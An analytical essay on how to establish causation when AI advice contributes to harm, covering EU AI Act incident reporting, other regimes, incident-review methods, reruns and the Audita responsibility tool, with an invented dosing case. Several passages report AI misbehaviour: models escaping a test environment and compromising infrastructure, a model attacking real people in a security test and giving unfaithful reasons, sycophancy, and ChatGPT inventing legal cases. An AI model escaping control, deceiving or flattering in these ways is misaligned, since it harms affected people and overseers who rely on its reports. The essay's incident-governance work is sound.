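The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, applies a form of the but-for test to incident reporting. It treats an incident or malfunction as a cause when the harm, "in its concrete form", would not have happened without it. The Commission adds that it is enough if the harm would have been reasonably likely, or more likely than not, to be avoided.

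The phrase "in its concrete form" makes the test easier to meet. If a patient would have died a week later anyway, the earlier death still counts as harm. The phrase makes no difference when the advice agreed with what the person making the decision already thought, because the harm would have taken the same form without the advice.

The Commission says causation can be indirect and gives four examples. In one, an AI system wrongly analyses a medical image, which leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient. In another, a system classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor fails to detect a condition "which otherwise would have been easily identified". This example is particularly important for advice because the Commission treats the system as an indirect cause even though the doctor could easily have found the condition.

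The other two examples are a loan refused because of a wrong credit score, and a recruitment program that rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. The recruitment program is closer to control than to advice, because the employer never considers the candidates the program rejects.

The test also requires something to have gone wrong with the system. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the provider's stated performance. If a provider correctly states that its program is right 95 per cent of the time, a wrong answer that harms somebody would still be within the stated performance. Yet the Commission lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, which suggests that a single wrong answer can count.

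The rules are harder to apply when someone rejects correct advice. If an AI system gave a warning like the one about the 39-fold overdose in San Francisco, and a doctor dismissed it, the provider could say that the system had worked. If the warning looked like thousands of trivial ones, that would be a design weakness, but not clearly a deviation or a malfunction.

### When the user's error excludes the incident

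The Commission then limits causation to cases where the user was using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident was not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users.

An invented example shows how this can conflict with the examples of indirect causation. An ambulance service uses an AI system to rate emergency calls, a high-risk use under the Act. The instructions tell dispatchers to read a summary of each call before accepting the rating. A caller describes the symptoms of a heart attack, but the system rates the call as low priority. The dispatcher, who has seen hundreds of correct ratings, accepts this one without reading the summary. The ambulance arrives too late and the patient dies.

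If the rating had been correct, the dispatcher would have sent an ambulance at once and the patient would probably have lived. The wrong rating is therefore an indirect cause, like the wrong low-risk classification in the Commission's example. But the patient would probably also have lived if the dispatcher had read the summary, so the provider could attribute the death to the dispatcher's error and conclude that it has nothing to report.

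The answer depends on whether over-reliance is "unexpected", and there is a good argument that it is not. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The Act's rules on human oversight require providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A provider can hardly call an error unexpected when the law requires it to prepare for that error.

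Some exclusion is still sensible. If the dispatcher had typed in details from a different call, and the system had rated them correctly, the incident would be of little use in judging the system. Authorities also have limited time, and reports of every careless act could make serious faults harder to find. The Commission could keep the exclusion for cases like these by stating that accepting a wrong output without checking it is a foreseeable error.

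As drafted, the exclusion leaves the decision to the provider, which has the strongest reason to blame the user. Much can depend on that decision, as in the American reports where a manufacturer attributed its heart monitor's missed heart attacks to "use error". The provider may also know little about what the dispatcher saw or thought. The deployer has that evidence and, when it identifies a serious incident, must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. But HSSIB found that hospital staff may not realise that software played a part.

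### How likely the link must be

The likelihood of causation can also decide whether a provider reports. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the dispatcher would have sent an ambulance at once after a correct rating, and a 50 per cent chance that a prompt ambulance would have saved the patient. The chance that the wrong rating caused the death is:

0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

A 45 per cent chance that a wrong rating caused the death is below the draft's "more probable" standard. Among 100 similar deaths, about 45 would be due to wrong ratings, but a provider judging each case separately could conclude every time that the system probably was not the cause. The provider would still have to report the death, because suspicion is enough to trigger a report when someone dies, and a 45 per cent chance is surely enough for suspicion. If the patient had survived with serious brain damage, this lower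 trigger would not apply, and the provider would have to decide whether 45 per cent was a "reasonable likelihood".

A high threshold doesn't suit a system that the Commission describes as an early warning. It requires the provider to make a judgement that should come at the end of an investigation, and it excludes the repeated, uncertain cases that reveal a shared fault.

AFME (2025), a trade association for European financial firms, told the Commission that combining "likely to be causal" with "indirect causality" was confusing without numerical criteria. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, but the dispute over the Australian bureau's 66 per cent figure shows that they would not make the estimates more reliable. AFME also disagreed with the guidance on altering a system. The draft can count software updates, configuration changes and modified logs as alterations, so it could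 affect ordinary repairs. This burden seems tolerable because a provider can make an urgent repair after notifying the authorities.

### Medical devices, aircraft and banks

Cases like the Commission's two medical examples may never lead to an injury report under Article 73. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device in EU law. If a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act, and reports deaths and injuries to the national device authorities under the EU's medical device regulations.

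Those regulations are in some ways better suited to advice. They define an incident to include "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer, so a confusing screen can be part of the incident even if a person made the mistake. Manufacturers must report a serious incident when a causal relationship with the device is "reasonably possible", which seems a lower threshold than reasonable likelihood. If a heart monitor displayed "normal" during a heart attack, investigators would ask whether that information was adequate instead of stopping at the instructions.

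Other sectors have exceptions too. Article 73 does not apply to AI systems built into aircraft, ships' equipment or motor vehicles that have their own EU safety rules. Banks and insurers report major computer failures under a separate financial law, so under Article 73 they would report only rights violations for credit scoring and insurance pricing. Trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If AI had given the advice over Überlingen, in the Panama hospital or on the Citigroup trader's screen, Article 73 would probably not have required a report of the resulting deaths, injuries or losses.

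### When the duties take effect

These duties have no practical effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The ambulance service's system would fall under the earlier date.

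The EU postponed Article 73 indirectly, by delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in a different chapter. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on its original proposal, explains that duties outside the delayed chapter may formally apply, but that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting.

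The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that deadline, and its consultation on the draft closed in November. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the final version was still unpublished after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. Latvijas Banka also lists the guidance as a draft. The Commission can therefore still resolve the conflict over users' errors before any provider has to apply the rule.

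Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose AI models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance is similar to the protection that air accident investigators offer witnesses, but much narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Nobody had accepted advice from an AI in that case, so it did not raise the question of user error.

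### The OECD definition and US state laws

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident more broadly, as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition includes use, so the system need not have malfunctioned, and users' errors are not excluded. The dispatcher's mistake would be part of an AI incident. Even a correct warning that somebody dismissed could qualify if the way people used the system led to the harm. The definition can be this broad because it helps governments and researchers classify events and does not oblige anyone to report them.

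California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer.

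Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The law therefore covers some harm that happens through a user's decision, such as when someone builds a weapon with a model's help. But it doesn't cover the harm when a doctor follows a model's wrong dosing advice, however many patients are affected.

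New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, among other conditions. Lawmakers later replaced much of that text with wording closer to California's.

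| Rule | Causal connection | Harm through a user's ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Established or reasonably likely; suspected, for a death | Covered, but the draft excludes "unexpected errors" |
| EU medical device rules | Reasonably possible | Covered, including errors due to ergonomic features |
| OECD definition | Direct or indirect | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on the type of incident | Not covered, apart from extreme cases |
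| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Not covered, apart from extreme cases |

### What the "overreliance" label assumes

Researchers also collect incidents that nobody had to report. The public AI Incident Database relies mainly on news stories. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has used a language model to sort the database's entries by the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. One category, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust or depend on AI too much, including in critical situations such as medical emergencies.

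In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The incident could count as overreliance, because the lawyers did not look the cases up. It could equally go under the repository's category for false or misleading information, because ChatGPT invented the cases. Both failures pass the but-for test, so a researcher who has to pick one main category must choose between them, much as a safety board does when it names one probable cause.

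The word also implies that the person relied on the output, but someone whose decision matches the output may have already agreed with it. The evidence of reliance is strong for the lawyers, who could not have thought of the invented cases themselves. News stories about a wrong diagnosis or a bad investment rarely include such evidence.

"Overreliance" implies a standard for how much reliance would have been right. When the NTSB applied the term to the Royal Majesty's officers, it could point to established watchkeeping practice. Someone labelling a short news story may not know what checks the user's job required, or whether there was time to make them.

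The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, with a third option for other or unclear causes. Advice does not fit this division well, because the AI produces the error and the human acts on it. The repository has a category for overreliance but none for people who reject correct advice. A rising count of overreliance could therefore mean that people were checking AI less, that more people were using it, or that the model sorting the entries had assigned more of the same kind of failure to the user.

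## How an AI incident review could assign causation

An incident review could collect the evidence about a user's reliance on AI that news stories usually lack. The cases from aviation, medicine and finance suggest six steps:

1. Preserve the system and its records. After the QRISK2 fault, the recalculated scores could not show how wrong the old ones had been, partly because patients' records had changed in the meantime.
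2. Reconstruct what the user saw. The Air France 447 investigators had to calculate where the flight director bars had been, because the recorder had not stored their position.
3. Establish what the user thought before the advice appeared. Over Überlingen, the Tupolev's instructor had ordered a descent two seconds before TCAS commanded a climb.
4. Test what other people would have done. Three Southwest crews had landed at Midway after similar braking reports shortly before flight 1248, so the decision to land was ordinary for that airline that night.
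5. Judge each causal link separately. Australian investigators did this after the Lockhart River crash, which allowed them to report failings several links away from the crew's actions.
6. State the findings apart from blame. The IAEA team in Panama described how the physicists, the software and the missing checks had contributed, and left responsibility to others.

A review would begin by preserving the evidence because it can disappear quickly. A provider may replace a model within weeks, and users may remember their first thoughts differently once they learn that the advice was wrong.

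### Records of the AI system

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. For the technical part of a review, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting the possible causes of an incident into three groups, illustrated here with an invented dosing assistant.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
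| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools | The training data included too few children's prescriptions |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular use | The database with the patient's latest weight was unavailable |
| Cognitive errors | Visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The assistant treated pounds as kilograms |

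"Cognitive" is a label for the type of mistake and does not imply that an AI thinks like a person. One failure can involve all three groups, since cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors. Separating the groups is useful because their remedies can differ. For example, the developer could retrain the assistant, while the hospital could repair the database connection.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system versions, the settings that affect random variation, and basic facts about any tools. Developers should also keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, any reasoning the model wrote out, and a list of changes in each version. After a severe incident, investigators may need access to the same version running under the same conditions.

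Companies do not always keep records for long enough. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally stored none for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. The Panama hospital took about seven months to find its error. A hospital that uses an AI assistant should therefore keep its own copy of the advice instead of depending on the provider's.

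### Adding the person who decides

The framework has no category for a person who makes the final decision, because it was designed for agents that act for themselves. Its four types of cognitive error would suit a person too. A doctor can overlook a warning, misunderstand it, choose badly or mistype a dose. But logs of the AI's inputs, outputs and written reasoning may not show how the advice looked on the user's screen or what the user thought of it, so a review of advice needs further evidence:

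- the screen as the user saw it, including anything hidden until the user scrolled or clicked;
- anything the user wrote or said about the decision before seeing the advice;
- how long the advice was open, and how the user had responded to similar advice before;
- which checks the job required, and whether there was time to do them.

The first item would have mattered at Citigroup, where the trader could see only 18 of 711 warnings without scrolling. The review should also cover the employer's decisions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of design changes after a system goes into use, its documented safeguards and who approved what.

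Evidence of what the user thought before seeing the advice is the hardest to get afterwards. A hospital could collect it in advance by having doctors enter their own estimate before the assistant shows its estimate, as researchers do in most experiments on reliance. This would take extra time, and busy doctors might type in anything to reach the advice, so the method makes the most sense for decisions that are rare and dangerous.

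### What reruns can establish

Investigators can give an AI system the same input again, whereas they cannot return a doctor to the moment before a decision. By changing only one fact in the input, they can run the but-for test as an experiment. For example, they can correct a patient's weight and see whether the assistant still suggests an overdose. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this general approach in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which studied simulated versions of a security test in which an AI model had attacked real people.

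Repeating the test shows how often each version of the input produces the error. Investigators can also use reruns to test a remedy before anyone installs it. The Air France 447 investigators could only recommend a review of how the flight director behaved during a stall, but someone investigating an AI assistant could add a safeguard in a rerun and measure its effect the same day.

This evidence covers only the link between the input and the advice. To find out whether the advice changed the doctor's decision, investigators still have to study people. Convincing reruns could distract them from that work, because the technical result would be more precise and certain than the findings about people.

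### Why AI advice is harder to reconstruct

A rerun is useful only if investigators have the right version of the system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become too flattering and agreeable. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. If a doctor had proposed a wrong dose that week, the model might have been more likely to agree, and an investigator who tested another version could miss this.

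Random variation is another difficulty, because many AI systems can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in every 100 runs. The chance that an investigator would see no error in 100 reruns is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Failure to reproduce the error is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong or that the system is safe. If the error appears in only one run in 100, changing an irrelevant detail may also seem to fix it.

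Advice may also come at the end of a long conversation. Suppose a doctor remarks early on that patients like this one usually need a high dose, and the assistant suggests an overdose 30 messages later. Investigators could remove the remark and rerun the conversation, but the assistant's next answer might change, and the doctor would then have replied differently. Keeping the doctor's later messages may make the conversation incoherent, and writing new ones requires guessing what the doctor would have said. The doctor's view and the advice may also be impossible to separate, because each influenced the other throughout.

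Many models produce a reasoning trace, a written account of the steps towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues point out that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. The AISI study found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it attacked were simulated. Investigators should treat a trace as a hypothesis to test. If it gives the patient's weight as the reason for a dose, they can change the weight and see whether the dose changes.

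### Audita's graded causes

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) present a method for calculating how responsible each party was for an accident involving several AI systems. The method uses a record in which each message identifies its author and the earlier messages that author acted on. Cryptographic seals make later alterations detectable.

Audita first excludes any command whose effect never reached the outcome. If a doctor sent a prescription before the assistant's recommendation appeared, for example, the recommendation could not have produced that prescription. The software then grades the remaining causes with the formula:

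responsibility = 1 / (number of causes changed together + number of other facts held fixed)

The calculation uses the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm. If correcting one message would have been enough, its author scores 1. If two messages were each sufficient to cause the harm, both must change, so each author scores 1/2. The two huntsmen who fire at once would each score 1/2, although neither passes the but-for test. A dosing program and a doctor who had independently reached the same wrong dose would also score 1/2 each.

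These scores need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of fault. Where correcting either of two mistakes would have prevented the harm, both parties score 1. This avoids the problem with the jury's percentages after the Cali crash, which had to total 100.

The software checks each cause by rerunning the incident with that cause changed. It then reports each party's duties, whether the party breached one, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was. The report can therefore show that a party broke a rule without affecting the outcome, as Knight Capital did with its badly worded certificate. A no-blame investigation could use the causal result and leave out the finding of breach.

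Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving arithmetic problems. On an error scale where 0 is perfect, a version that never saw the correct answers scored 0.159, while a language model asked to pick the culprit scored 0.589. The benchmark used much the same definition of responsibility as Audita, so these results show that the software applies the definition well, but they don't show that the definition is right.

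In a separate test on simulated accidents with no culprit, the language models named somebody every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Audita named nobody in 300 such cases.

The method has several limits:

- It needs a complete record. Influence through an unrecorded conversation is invisible to it.
- Exact reruns require a fixed model on a controlled server. With a model that a company hosts and may change, reruns provide only statistical support.
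- When Du and Chen gave a reduced version ordinary logs that could not be rerun, it did no better overall than the language models.
- It covers events that happen at a definite time, not harm that builds up gradually.
- All the quantitative evidence comes from simulations and language-model tasks, not real accidents.

The largest obstacle to assigning causation to advice is that nobody can rerun the person who made the decision. Audita can include human supervisors as parties, but a replay requires some assumption about what a doctor would have done with different advice. Its findings of breach also depend on the duties entered into it. In one test, changing only those duties reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases without changing the causal result. A hospital could therefore make a doctor look culpable by adding a general duty to verify everything.

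### Who should investigate

The provider can start investigating fastest because it has the model, the documentation and the engineers who built the system, so there is good reason to involve it. Letting it decide the cause is harder to justify, because developers have little incentive to share some of their findings and outsiders cannot easily check them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate incidents but does not specifically require AI system providers to report the result. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

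The security test that AISI studied shows how several parties can have an interest in what is found to be the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the company's own model, while AISI examined an incident in a test it had designed and run with internet access. Publishing both analyses was useful because each organisation could check the other, but neither was disinterested. AISI said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

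For a separate group of incidents in its own security testing, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR has much better access than most outsiders, but it depends on its host's consent, as an IAEA expert mission does.

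Proposals for a more permanent arrangement borrow from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an argument by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should create independent authorities to investigate AI incidents and should separate reporting from liability. The paper also supports keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart, warning that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

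*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government system modelled partly on NTSB investigations and partly on the rules the Federal Aviation Administration makes after accidents. Companies would report any event that weakened a claim in their safety case for national security. The system would suit threats from powerful AI models better than local errors, such as a wrong dose in one hospital. A single agency that both investigated incidents and wrote the rules would also lack the separation that lets the NTSB criticise the regulator.

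The strongest reason to have an independent body investigate accidents involving automated advice is that no single organization holds all the evidence. The provider has the model, while the hospital has the screen settings, the patient's record and access to the doctor. Each can attribute the accident to the part the other controls. An investigator with the legal power to obtain evidence from both could examine it together.

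*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries but lack the investigators that aviation has. A single board covering all those industries would need experts on hospitals, cockpits and trading floors as well as AI. It may be more practical for existing bodies, such as HSSIB in England, to lead investigations in their own fields and share a technical laboratory that can preserve and rerun models. Fields without such a body would still need one.

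No board could examine every mistake, so most reviews would remain with hospitals and providers. An independent body could concentrate on severe harm and on errors that recur in several places. It would need reports from users as well as automated alarms to find these cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

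### What to protect and what to publish

A doctor might admit to accepting a dose without reading it only if the admission cannot be used in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. But the findings also need to be public, because patients need to know why they were harmed and other hospitals need to know about the fault. In 1934, the United States resolved this conflict in aviation by publishing accident findings but barring their use in damages suits.

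An AI review could treat testimony and machine records differently, because a log records the same facts however it is later used. Investigators could keep interviews confidential while giving courts the version history, the displayed advice and the rerun results. They would still have to remove patients' details and protect some trade secrets. Injured patients would then have evidence for a claim that didn't depend mainly on the doctor's honesty.

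Protection should also have exceptions, as it does in air accident investigations. Confidentiality should not cover deliberate concealment, because that is the conduct that most needs correcting.

### One cause or several

When automated advice leads to harm, a system has produced the advice and a person has acted on it. A finding with only one cause leaves out at least one of these. Du and Chen found a similar pattern among AI systems. In their arithmetic tests, 95 to 98 per cent of failures involved both a model that made a mistake and another that should have caught it.

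Investigators can list several contributing factors without ranking them, then use their recommendations to say which correction is most urgent and who should make it. The recommendations focus attention, as naming a single cause would, without requiring investigators to decide who contributed most to the incident.

### A wrong dose, step by step

An invented case shows how the six steps work together. A hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patients' records and suggests doses. One drug requires 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 60 kilograms, but an old note in the record gives the weight in pounds, as "132" with no unit. The assistant suggests 132 milligrams instead of 60. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient has a serious bleed.

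**Preserving the system.** The hospital saves the patient's record and the assistant's logs the next day, and the provider keeps a copy of the version that gave the advice. Investigators rerun the original request 200 times, and the assistant suggests 132 milligrams in 150 of them, or 75 per cent. When they add "pounds" to the old note, it does so in only 2 of 200 runs, or 1 per cent. Using the formula for the attributable share:

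(0.75 − 0.01) / 0.75 = 0.99

The missing unit therefore almost certainly explains the wrong suggestion. But when investigators restore the original note and instruct the assistant to use only the latest weight, the error also nearly disappears. The hospital could have prevented the error by labelling the weight, and the provider could have prevented it by designing the assistant to notice the conflict. Investigators cannot determine from the reruns which of them should have done so.

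A reconstruction of the screen shows that the suggested dose appeared in large type, while the patient weight used to calculate it was on a second page. The doctor accepted the dose after six seconds without opening that page. The log does not show whether the doctor noticed that the dose was high.

**The doctor's view before the advice.** Ten minutes before opening the assistant, the doctor had written "usual dose for weight" in the patient's notes. In a confidential interview, the doctor says they had not worked out a figure. This evidence is not conclusive, but nothing suggests the doctor had already settled on 132 milligrams.

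Investigators test 180 other doctors who have not heard about the accident, randomly dividing them into three groups of 60. All the doctors see the same patient record, mixed in with several ordinary ones.

| What the doctors saw | Doctors who prescribed 132 mg |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 6 of 60 |
| The suggestion, with the weight on a second page | 27 of 60 |
| The suggestion, with the weight beside it | 7 of 60 |

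Nearly half the doctors made the same mistake when they saw the original screen, so this doctor's response was common. The share attributable to the suggestion is:

(0.45 − 0.10) / 0.45 = 0.78

With groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. The hospital's logs are some evidence that the experiment was realistic, because they contain 40 other suggestions with the same error and doctors accepted 17 of them, or 43 per cent. The hospital also needs to check the patients in those 17 cases.

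**Judging the links.** Among similar patients, 8 per cent have a serious bleed after an overdose of this size and 2 per cent after the correct dose. The chance that the overdose caused this bleed is therefore (8 − 2) / 8, or 75 per cent. The chance that the bleed would not have happened without the assistant's suggestion is about:

0.78 × 0.75 = 0.58

Investigators also find that pharmacists used to check every dose of this drug and caught 16 of the last 20 overdoses. The hospital ended these checks when it introduced the assistant.

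| Factor | What it affected | Likelihood for that link | Likelihood for the bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight without a unit | The suggestion | 99 per cent | 58 per cent |
| The assistant's suggestion | The prescription | 78 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Weight on a second page | The prescription | 74 per cent | 56 per cent |
| No pharmacist's check | The dose reaching the patient | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |
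| The doctor's prescription | The bleed | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |

The last column multiplies the chances for each link, which assumes they are independent. Every factor passes the Australian bureau's 66 per cent threshold for its own link, so all five could be contributing factors. If investigators applied the same threshold to the bleed itself, only the doctor's prescription would pass, and the doctor would look like the sole cause on the same evidence.

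**Stating the finding.** The investigators leave it to others to judge whether the doctor should have opened the second page or the provider should have designed a better screen. They recommend showing the weight beside the dose, warning doctors when recorded weights conflict, and restoring the pharmacist's check. Their finding reads:

> The patient received 132 milligrams of the drug instead of 60, and the overdose probably caused the bleeding. The assistant suggested that dose because it treated an old weight in pounds as kilograms. The doctor accepted the suggestion and probably would not have prescribed that dose without it. The error probably reached the patient because the main screen did not show the weight and no pharmacist checked the dose. Each "probably" means a likelihood above 66 per cent for that link alone. This finding does not assign blame or liability.
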